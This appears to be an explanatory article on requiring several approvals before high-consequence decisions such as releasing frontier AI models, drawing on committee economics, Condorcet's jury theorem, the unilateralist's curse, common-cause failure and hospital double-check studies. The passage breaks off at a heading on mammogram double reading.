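# Requiring several people to agree before a high-consequence decision: vetoes, two-key approval and joint sign-off on frontier AI models

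## What it means to need more than one approval

Some decisions take effect only if two or more people or organisations agree to them. Governments, banks and hospitals use such rules mostly where one person's mistake or bad intent could do great harm. A well-known example is the launch of a Minuteman, an American nuclear missile that the Air Force keeps in underground silos. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how two officers received a coded order, checked it, and each took a key from a small safe. They had to turn the keys at the same time, in switches 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. The missiles would launch only after a further "vote" arrived from another control centre or an airborne command post.

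Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, found no arrangement as simple as two-key approval for releasing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable yet built. At OpenAI, an internal group makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and a board committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can halt a release. He could not readily tell from Anthropic's share prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

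An approval is a yes to a proposal. A key is an approval that the rules require before the proposal can go ahead, and a keyholder is the person or body that can give or withhold it. A veto is the power to stop a proposal by withholding approval. A false approval occurs when keyholders approve something they should have refused, and a wrongful refusal occurs when they block something they should have approved. The default outcome is what happens if the keyholders do not agree. For a missile or a new model, the default is not to launch or release it. That is often safe, but a default can also do harm, as when a hospital's managers cannot agree on a treatment and the patient goes without it.

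### The scale of rules

Approval rules fall along a single scale, according to how many people have to say yes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, write n for the number of people in a group and k for the smallest number whose agreement carries a proposal. The group accepts if k or more members accept, and otherwise it refuses. It follows that n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block. In a group of five the scale looks like this:

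| Rule | Approvals it takes to go ahead | Refusals it takes to block |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member may act | 1 | 5 |
| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |
| All must agree | 5 | 1 |

Only the bottom rule, proceed-by-all, gives every member a veto. Under four of five a lone objector needs an ally.

A rule that lets any member act alone is easy to confuse with a rule that gives the decision to one person. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock illustrate the difference in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* with the example of road repairs. If any resident can order the city to mend a street at all taxpayers' expense, each will weigh the whole benefit against a small share of the cost, and the city will spend far too much on roads. The average taxpayer does better if the city gives the power to one commissioner, who may decide badly but is the only person who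 can order repairs.

Buchanan and Tullock consider how two costs change as more members must agree to a decision. The first is the harm a member can expect from decisions that others take against his interest. It falls as more must agree and reaches zero at unanimity, since nobody willingly consents to his own loss. The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises slowly at first and then steeply. When few must agree, a member who asks too much for his consent gets nothing because the others turn to someone else, but when everyone must agree, each member can hold out for most of the gain. They argue that a rational member chooses the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs. Where a decision could ruin him, he will want something close to unanimity. Their example is rezoning, where changing the permitted use of a plot may need the near-consensus of the neighbouring owners.

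These two pairs of economists want a second approval for different reasons. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people's interests conflict, so each keyholder protects himself from the rest, while Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members want the same thing and differ only in what they have noticed. The difference matters for a company because its chief executive may misjudge how dangerous a product is and may also have financial or competitive reasons to play the danger down. A second keyholder with the same reasons can help correct the misjudgment but will probably do little about the motive.

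A rule that sets only the number of approvals also leaves open who gives them. If any two of ten managers can approve, a proposer can go to the two most agreeable. If the rule names the head of finance and the head of safety, the proposer can't choose the approvers, and either one can block the proposal. The order of review matters too, though more for the effort required than for the outcome. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a committee that requires unanimity passes the same proposals as a chain of command in which each level must approve, but the chain takes less effort because its upper levels review only what the lower levels have approved.

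### Four jobs for a second person

When a rule requires two people, the second may be there to do any of at least four jobs, all of which exist in a bank.

The first is custody, which means guarding an object so that nobody can get at it alone. *Internal Routine and Controls*, a manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, recommends "joint custody" or dual control for reserve cash, unissued cheques and similar items. Different employees hold the two keys, or the two halves of a combination, that open the vault. If both keep their part secure, only collusion can defeat the control. The second keyholder does not judge whether the bank is spending its money sensibly. AI companies can protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, in a similar way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several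 parties among the access controls on the weights of unreleased models.

Authentication means confirming that an order is genuine. A bank clerk who gets an emailed request for a large transfer does this by calling the customer on the number already on file before sending the money. According to the National Park Service, missile crews had to agree that a message was authentic before they unlocked the box with the keys.

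Verification means checking that someone has carried out a step correctly. The FDIC asks banks to split each transaction so that one employee's work confirms that another's was properly authorised, recorded and settled. A loan officer, for example, should do no more than one of these: make a loan, pay out the money, or take the repayments. A nurse who recalculates the dose a colleague has drawn up is also verifying.

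Approvers exercise judgment when they ask whether an action is wise. A bank's board, for example, limits how much each officer may lend, and larger requests go to a committee, which can ask whether the bank should lend to the borrower at all. A loan may be a bad idea even if the application is genuine, the paperwork is correct and the vault is secure.

Only judgment can stop a reckless decision. Custody stops thieves, authentication stops impostors, and verification stops slips, but all three let a reckless decision through if the right person made it and the staff carried it out properly. The missile keys belong with these three. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the Air Force's public affairs staff, describes a system meant to prevent a launch without the President's order and guarantee one with it. Requiring votes from two crews serves the first aim. To serve the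 second, several control centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, and the Air Force screens out people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. An officer who refuses on grounds of conscience does withhold a key, but the designers have treated that refusal as a fault and planned around it.

Verification and judgment are harder to tell apart in a company than in a missile silo. When a company has written safety thresholds for its models, one reviewer may check whether a model meets them, and another may judge whether releasing it is a good idea even if it does. A reviewer with authority only over the first question can't refuse approval because of the second. OpenAI's board committee has the wider authority, at least on paper. Stokel-Walker reports that under an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release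 even if the model would otherwise meet the company's thresholds.

One signature often serves several purposes, so people tend to overestimate what an approval requirement does. Many organisations require two executives to sign a large cheque, which makes it harder for one of them to steal. The second executive may also consider whether the purchase is worth making, depending on the person, the time available, and how colleagues would react to a refusal.

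### Veto, advice, consultation and review

A person may also do the fourth job, judging whether an action is wise, without the power to stop it. A good way to tell whether they have that power is to ask what happens if they say no.

An objection is only advice if the decision-maker may go ahead anyway. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. Consultation is weaker still, because the decision-maker may choose whether to ask. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including on whether a proposed deployment (making a model available for use, inside the company or to customers) is safe. Advice and consultation can change minds, and a chief executive who overrules a written warning takes a personal risk that he would not otherwise run, but one person still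 makes the decision.

Review after an action comes too late to stop it, though the prospect of review may deter people. The FDIC distinguishes preventative controls, meant to prevent bad events, from detective controls, which expose weaknesses so that the bank can correct them. As a detective control, it recommends that every employee be away for at least two consecutive weeks a year while someone else does their work, since an embezzler usually has to be present to manipulate the records. This suits a crime that leaves traces and a loss that the bank can absorb, but it would not suit a missile launch.

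Official descriptions can be accurate and still blur these categories. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to outside customers, and that the company's determinations "may be reviewed with" the advisory group. The review is compulsory, but that does not by itself mean that anyone other than the decider must approve.

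A keyholder whose signature is required can stop a proposal by doing nothing, but a body that only has the right to step in lets the proposal through if it does nothing. OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". On that description, a committee that doesn't object to a release because it is slow, badly informed or polite has in effect approved it.

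An approver's real power can also exceed its formal power. In July 2026 OpenAI opened its model GPT-5.6 to the public after weeks in which only partners vetted by the American government could use it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026), the administration had requested a staggered release under an executive order that asks companies to voluntarily share certain models before release. OpenAI nonetheless waited for approval and made "many changes" in the meantime. Anthropic had recently faced export controls amid fears about what its own models could do in cyberattacks, so OpenAI had some reason to treat the request as more than a request. It is arguable whether the government held a key, but both it and OpenAI acted as though it did.

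### What people hope for and what they fear

A second approval is meant to stop more reckless proposals, because another person may catch what the first one missed or refuse what the first one wanted for bad reasons. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, requiring more approvals from a group of fixed size makes it less likely to accept bad projects, but also less likely to accept good ones. Their earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, finds a similar tradeoff for whole organisations. Those that require approval at every level accept fewer bad projects than those where a single approval is enough, but they also reject more good ones.

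Opponents of extra keys mainly fear gridlock. This includes wrongful refusals, delay, and the bargaining that Buchanan and Tullock describe, in which a keyholder with no objection to a proposal withholds consent to get something else. Gridlock can also work against caution. If a company needs the same signatures to withdraw a faulty product as it needed to launch it, the extra keys make the product harder to withdraw.

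The other fear is that sharing a decision blurs responsibility for it. The FDIC wants two people at the vault, but it wants each teller to have a cash drawer that nobody else can open, because if several people share a drawer and money goes missing, the bank cannot tell who is answerable. Two people who sign the same form are in a similar position to two tellers who share a drawer. Sah and Stiglitz deliberately leave this problem out by assuming that a person's error rate stays the same however the organisation is structured. If each signer reads less carefully because the other is also reading, the second approval will prevent fewer false approvals than their formula predicts, and possibly none.

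## Fewer reckless approvals, more wrongful refusals

Sah and Stiglitz assume that a reviewer's error rate stays the same whoever else is checking. In an invented example that makes the same assumption, a company considers 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are unsafe. Each reviewer approves 20% of the unsafe proposals and 90% of the safe ones. One reviewer working alone would approve 20 unsafe proposals and block 90 safe ones.

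Now suppose the company adds a second reviewer, who is exactly as good as the first and makes mistakes independently, and requires both to approve. Of the proposals that got past the first reviewer, the second approves 4 of the 20 unsafe ones and 729 of the 810 safe ones, so the pair blocks 171 safe proposals in all. Adding the second reviewer prevents 16 false approvals and causes 81 more wrongful refusals.

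The exchange is worthwhile if 16 false approvals do more harm than 81 wrongful refusals, which requires one false approval to be more than about five times as harmful as one wrongful refusal. Some decisions easily meet this condition. A company that wrongly refuses a good product can often revise the proposal and try again, losing some months of sales, but it may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous product.

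In this company, the second reviewer refuses 97 proposals that the first approved, and 81 of them are safe. These vetoes are therefore wrong about five times out of six, but the rule can still be a good one if the unsafe proposals it blocks would do enough harm.

The break-even point depends heavily on the share of unsafe proposals. If only 10 of the 1,000 were unsafe, the second key would prevent fewer than two false approvals and block 89 more safe proposals, so it would be worthwhile only if a false approval were at least about 56 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. If half were unsafe, the second key would be worthwhile even if a false approval were only a little more than half as harmful. A company therefore gets more from a second key if it requires one only for the kinds of proposal that are most likely to be dangerous. Each additional key also helps less. A third reviewer would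 prevent about 3 more false approvals and block 73 more safe proposals, which is worthwhile only if a false approval is at least about 23 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging the same two reviewers. In a hierarchy, both must approve a project. In a polyarchy, either may approve it, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. A hierarchy loosely resembles a bureaucracy and a polyarchy a market, since an inventor turned down by one firm can try another, but an inventor turned down by the only bureau has no one else to ask.

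Let p be the chance that one reviewer approves a project of a given kind. A hierarchy approves it with probability p × p, or p². A polyarchy approves it if the first reviewer says yes, or if the first says no and the second says yes, which has probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). This is larger than p² unless p is 0 or 1, so a polyarchy accepts more projects of both kinds.

To find out which does better, write p₁ for the chance that a reviewer approves a good project and p₂ for the chance that he approves a bad one. Let α be the share of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good project and x₂ the loss from a bad one. The hierarchy does better when

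α x₁ p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂).

With the figures above, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × x₁, or 0.081x₁, and the right side is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × x₂, or 0.016x₂. The hierarchy does better when x₂ is more than 81/16 times x₁, the same break-even as before.

Sah and Stiglitz explain the condition by imagining that both reviewers examine every project. Either system accepts a project that both reviewers like and rejects one that both dislike. The systems differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether an organisation should, on average, go ahead with projects that divide its reviewers. If it should, the hierarchy's second review does harm.

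| Rule | Unsafe approved | Safe blocked | Total cost if a false approval costs 2 | Total cost if a false approval costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 90 | 130 | 290 |
| Both of two must approve | 4 | 171 | 179 | 211 |
| Either of two may approve | 36 | 9 | 81 | 369 |

The table measures harm in units of one wrongful refusal. The harm from using one reviewer is always exactly midway between the harm from letting either of two reviewers approve and the harm from requiring both, so one reviewer is never the best choice unless a second review is expensive. The company should let either reviewer approve if false approvals do little harm, and require both if they do a lot.

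Organisations can also combine the two arrangements. For example, a proposal might need approval from both members of a pair of reviewers, and if refused, it could go to a second pair working separately. This system passes about 8 unsafe proposals and blocks about 32 safe ones, fewer of each than a single reviewer would. Sah and Stiglitz prove that by adding enough such layers, an organisation can come as close as it likes to perfect selection, as long as its members do better than chance. The only limit is the cost of the reviews. The proof assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, and real appeals have a further weakness because the same proposer may keep trying until some pair makes a mistake.

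### How a second check changes the first

So far the reviewers have judged each proposal as if they were alone, but a reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same proposal may sensibly judge it differently. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz suppose that each reviewer sees a project's true value plus a random error, and approves the project if the result is above some cut-off. They find that reviewers in a polyarchy set a higher cut-off than reviewers in a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, the lower reviewer knows that someone will recheck any project he approves, and the upper reviewer knows that every project he sees has already passed one check. A reviewer in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck his approvals, and that someone else has already rejected some of the projects he sees.

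This shift isn't necessarily careless. Suppose each reviewer relaxes a little because there is a second one, and approves 32% of unsafe proposals and 95% of safe ones. Together they now pass about 10 unsafe proposals and block about 88 safe ones, which is still better on both counts than one strict reviewer, who passes 20 and blocks 90. But if they relax until each approves 45% of unsafe proposals, the pair passes about 20 of them, as many as one strict reviewer, and the second key adds no protection.

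Once reviewers adjust their standards, Sah and Stiglitz can no longer say for certain that a polyarchy accepts more good projects or that a hierarchy rejects more bad ones. With fixed error rates, a worse mix of projects favours the hierarchy. But in an example where gains and losses are equal and reviewers set their own cut-offs, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half the projects are good. Its reviewers apply stricter standards, and a rejected good project still gets a second chance.

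Reviewers have less reason to adjust when each receives only a favourable or unfavourable signal that is right more often than not for both good and bad projects. Sah and Stiglitz show that a reviewer in this position does better by following the signal than by voting against it, whatever the committee's size and however many approvals it requires. They do not compare following the signal with always voting yes, which can be tempting when approval must be unanimous.

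### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published an argument for trusting majorities. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each member has the same chance, better than one half, of being right. If members' errors are independent and each votes for the answer he believes in, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, because members who err are usually outvoted. The chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three members who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong only if at least two err on the same question, which happens about 10% of the time.

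The theorem applies directly to the company's reviewers, who are right about 80% of unsafe proposals and 90% of safe ones. With five independent reviewers, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule for five reviewers | Unsafe approved | Safe blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may approve | 67 | 0 |
| Majority | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Four of five | 0.7 | 73 |
| All must approve | 0.03 | 369 |

Requiring four approvals out of five leads to fewer errors of both kinds than the two-key rule, which wrongly approves 4 models and wrongly refuses 171. Moving from a majority to four of five is worthwhile if a false approval is more than about 13 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, but requiring all five is worthwhile only if it is more than about 460 times as bad. A company with five good reviewers would need a very strong reason to give each of them a veto.

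The case for vetoes is stronger when each reviewer is more likely to miss a danger than to spot it, because Condorcet's theorem then implies that adding reviewers makes a majority vote less reliable. Suppose each reviewer recognises a subtle hazard only 40% of the time. Three reviewers voting by majority would refuse 35% of such proposals, and five would refuse only 32%. If all five had to approve, the group would refuse 92%, because any reviewer who noticed the hazard could block the proposal.

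Independence is the assumption real groups are least likely to meet. Five reviewers who trained together and read the same report may all miss the same thing, and then most of the gains in the table disappear.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of many people can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic person. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the resulting excess of bad actions the unilateralist's curse. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much. One of their examples is cooling the planet by putting sulphate particles into the air. If twenty countries could each do it and nineteen decide against it, the twentieth can still go ahead. Another is Thomas Austin, a landowner who in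 1859 had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia, where they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, N unbiased people who all want the common good each estimate an action's value, and each acts if their estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors and the true value V is negative, one person wrongly acts with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. When V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person wrongly acts about 16% of the time, and at least one person in a group of four does so about half the time. In the 1,000-proposal example, ten reviewers who could each approve alone would let through 89 of the 100 unsafe proposals.

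Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to get further above the truth, even though its average estimate tends to get closer to it.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution, though they note that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest differences about the common good. If the company in the example required ten reviewers to approve unanimously, they would block 586 of the 900 safe proposals.

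### Should a lone dissenter give way?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People who can each undertake or spoil an action on their own should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the excess actions or refusals that the curse would otherwise cause. To follow this principle, they can share their evidence before deciding, although that is sometimes impractical and may not end their disagreement. They can also raise their own cut-offs by reasoning that their judgment matters only if everyone else has judged otherwise. In the model, if true values follow a normal distribution around zero with the same spread as the errors, the best cut-off is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. This is similar to the caution that Sah and Stiglitz found in polyarchies. Alternatively, people can keep their own opinion but let a law, a majority vote or an agreed person decide.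 Even a rule that only the tallest member may act would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism.

The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that history seems to contain many useful dissenters. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the American war in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats this as a concession that the historical record does not support the principle.

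Bostrom and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that people may remember successful dissenters better than failed ones, which is plausible but hard to check without a count of the failures. The second is that perhaps Ellsberg should have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. This weakens the principle, because a dissenter who may choose the voters can usually find some who agree with him. The third and best reply is that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to move them towards the right amount of independent action. If so, the principle is useful only where people are not already too reluctant to act alone, and someone has to judge whether that is true in a given field.

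A vote among those able to act also leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. If the companies able to build a dangerous technology voted on whether to release it, the firms that had declined to build it would have no say.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it matters in many ordinary cases, because institutions already guard against it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since later stages of testing exist to catch them. Markets benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think worthless. In his view, the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, areas with weak regulation and new technologies, and he names future artificial intelligence as a case of all three. That seems right, and it suggests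 that a second key is most useful in these cases, because an early reviewer can be lenient only if a later one will check.

The principle is harder to apply to a keyholder who wants to refuse. Taken at face value, it advises a lone objector to discount his objection, and if every keyholder did so fully, the unanimity rule would amount to a majority vote. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the organisation required unanimity. In the 1,000-proposal example, a split between the two reviewers means the proposal is probably safe, but if a false approval does ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the objector should still refuse. He has better reason to give way if the refusal itself does serious harm, or if his estimate of the danger already accounts for the size of the possible loss and is only more pessimistic than everyone else's.

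### What experiments with committees found

The theory assumes that groups can use their members' separate judgments. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), the economists Blinder and Morgan tested whether groups decide better than individuals. Blinder had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and left with the impression that committees are slow to act.

In their first experiment, 100 people, mostly Princeton undergraduates, drew coloured balls from a computerised urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At a random point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and participants had to guess which colour it was. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw they took after the change. They played 30 rounds alone and 60 in groups of five. Half of the group rounds were decided by majority rule,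 and the other half required all five to agree.

Individuals guessed wrong 15.7% of the time and groups 10.7%. Part of this 5-point gap came from practice. When Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each kind of play, the gap shrank to 2.9 points but remained statistically significant. Groups needed no more draws than individuals before deciding. They almost certainly took more time, which the experimenters did not record, and time is what matters to a company waiting to release a product.

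The improvement is much smaller than Condorcet's theorem would predict for five independent people. If each were wrong 15.7% of the time, a majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. But all five members sat at one computer and watched the same draws, so an unrepresentative sample misled all of them. The group could correct a member who had miscounted or was about to guess too soon, but it had no other sample to check the draws against.

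Groups did equally well under both voting rules, guessing correctly 89.2% of the time by majority and 89.5% when all had to agree. They needed slightly fewer draws under unanimity. Once three or four members agreed, the others nearly always joined them at once, so requiring all five to agree gave the minority little extra influence. This is some evidence that a veto has less effect in a friendly discussion than the formal rule suggests. The experiment is weak evidence about wrongful refusals, because the students eventually had to name a colour and neither colour was the safe choice, whereas a keyholder's refusal usually leaves things as they are.

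A second experiment was closer to Blinder's old job. Students set interest rates in a simulated economy, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% after a shock whose timing and direction they did not know. Groups again did better, by almost exactly the same margin, and again needed no more information before acting. In the published article, *Are two heads better than one?*, Blinder and Morgan could not explain the results by assuming that a group simply follows its average, median or best player. *Committees versus individuals*, which reports an experiment at the London School of Economics, gives part of the explanation. Committees of five gained something from majority voting and a significant further amount from sharing information and seeing how the others voted. This is a reason to let keyholders talk, although talking also makes their judgments less independent.

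Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at Berkeley and again found that groups did better than individuals. This time they gave some groups a leader, the member who had scored highest when playing alone, who announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double. Groups with leaders did no better than groups without. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, as one would expect when the extra members see the same numbers.

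## Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Keyholders who read the same report or trained in the same field may tend to be wrong on the same cases, like the students in Blinder and Morgan's groups. Their judgments are then correlated.

As before, let p be the chance that a reviewer approves an unsafe proposal, and suppose it is the same for both reviewers. The correlation r is 0 if one reviewer's mistake gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if the two always reach the same verdict. To find how often both approve, count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both approve minus p², which is the chance that both would approve if they judged independently. The correlation is this covariance divided by the variance of one score, p(1 − p). It follows that

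chance that both approve = p² + r p(1 − p).

The right-hand side also equals rp + (1 − r)p², so the pair behaves as if the second reviewer copied the first on a share r of proposals and judged the rest independently.

In the company with 1,000 proposals, each reviewer approves 20% of the 100 unsafe ones, and two independent reviewers together approve 4. If r is 0.5, they approve 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, so 12 unsafe proposals get through and the second key prevents 8 false approvals instead of 16. The second key also blocks fewer safe proposals. One reviewer blocks 90 of the 900 safe ones, and by the same formula the pair blocks about 131 instead of 171, so the second key adds about 41 blocked proposals instead of 81.

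When reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the second key prevents fewer false approvals and adds fewer wrongful refusals. Both are multiplied by 1 − r, so the second key is still worthwhile only if a false approval does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. But the second reviewer's salary and the days spent waiting for the review stay the same, so a small benefit may no longer outweigh them.

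Reviewers' mistakes may be more correlated on dangerous proposals than on safe ones. Two reviewers may both miss a new kind of hazard because nobody taught them to look for it, while their reasons for refusing a safe proposal may differ more. The table shows how much this difference in correlation matters.

| Correlation on unsafe proposals | Correlation on safe proposals | Unsafe approved | Safe blocked | Break-even ratio | Total cost if a false approval costs 10 |
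|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | | 20 | 90 | | 290 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 171 | 5 | 211 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 131 | 5 | 251 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 17 | 155 | 20 | 323 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 7 | 106 | 1.3 | 178 |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.8 on unsafe proposals and 0.2 on safe ones, two keys are better than one only when a false approval is at least about 20 times as harmful as a false rejection. If the correlations are reversed, the second key blocks few additional safe proposals. This could happen when both reviewers recognize harmless proposals but look for different dangers.

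Adding reviewers does little about a blind spot they all share. Suppose 10 of the 100 unsafe proposals contain a hazard that nobody in the profession recognises, and each reviewer independently approves one in nine of the other 90. A single reviewer approves 20 unsafe proposals, as before. If two reviewers must both approve, about 11 get through. With three, about 10 do, and requiring ten reviewers would let through the same 10.

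### Common-cause failure

Engineers install a second pump or sensor for much the same reason that organisations require a second signature, and they have spent about fifty years studying why the original and the backup sometimes fail together. They call this a common-cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into a root cause, the basic fault, and a coupling factor, whatever exposes several components to that fault. For example, if two pressure sensors share a tapping point in a pipe and solids plug it, both miss a rise in pressure. The solids are the root cause and the shared tapping point is the coupling factor. When two reviewers rely on the same test report, the report is also a coupling factor.

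The most common way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part βλ that strikes all the components at once. Suppose a safety system has two sensors, either of which is enough to trigger it, and engineers test both at intervals of τ. If λ counts the failures that stay hidden until the next test, the average chance that the system fails when needed is approximately

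[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

If λτ is 0.02, one sensor alone would fail about once in every 100 times it was needed, and two independent sensors would both fail about once in 7,500. With β at 10%, the pair fails about once in 900, and shared causes account for about nine-tenths of those failures. Even this modest amount of coupling removes most of the theoretical gain. Ten per cent is the top of the range for sensors in the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. Rausand and Lundteigen also consider three sensors of which two must respond. The first term, for independent failures, grows. The second, for shared causes, stays the same because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every sensor, so changing the voting rule cannot reduce that part of the risk.

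Making the second component different from the first helps, but it is easy to overestimate the difference. Some American nuclear plants have backup water pumps driven by electric motors alongside others driven by turbines. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, pumps of both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for risk analysts at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes the case and cautions that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. Separating components seems to help too. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, the regulator's analysts found that only about a tenth involved similar components in different reactor units.

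### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers hoped to get independence by having separate people write the same program. In N-version programming, several teams work from one specification, the finished programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. With two programs, the rule is closer to proceed-by-all. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

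Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

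Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Given how rarely each one failed, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases and one from Irvine failed on all of them, so the Irvine program, used as a backup, could not have corrected any of the Virginia program's errors.

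About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and testing tend to remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, when a keyholder sees a proposal only after several rounds of checking, the remaining flaws are probably ones that people like him tend to miss.

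Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper makes the experiment's limits fairly clear. The programmers all worked on one small problem, and most had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, although the most experienced one made several of the same mistakes as the others. The experiment also does not show that extra versions are useless. No more than eight programs ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time, but hardly anyone can afford to write 27 versions.

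### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it, especially if the drug is dangerous. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse mentions the drug or the dose, the check is primed, and the second nurse may see what she expects to see.

Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double checks, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 examined whether double checking reduced harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks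 from primed ones, so most of this literature can't show whether independence matters.

Researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney recorded whether nurses' second checks were independent. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check compared each dose with the patient's chart. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and explained step by step how to do one. Nurses checked independently for 36 of those doses, or 1%. Another 92.5% received a primed check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result.

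Error rates were almost identical with and without a complete check by a second nurse, at 72 and 71 errors per 100 doses. The count included any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except late doses. Only 231 doses went without a complete check, so the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. The checks took about 107 hours of the second nurse's time for every 1,000 doses.

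Double checks were associated with fewer errors when they were optional. Nurses asked for one on about a quarter of the doses that did not require it, and the error rate for those doses was 29 per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Less experienced nurses asked more often, perhaps because they were unsure and wanted a real second opinion. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, so the doses or the nurses may have differed in other ways.

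These results count against primed checks as hospitals routinely perform them, but they provide almost no evidence about independent ones, since 36 doses are too few to judge. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, made a similar point in its reply to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, and favours independent checks for selected uses. One small trial supports this position, although two-thirds of the pairs of nurses told to double-check in a simulated case still missed the errors that the researchers had planted. Of those 21 pairs, 7 found the errors, against 2 of 22 pairs told to check singly.

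### Reading a mammogram twice

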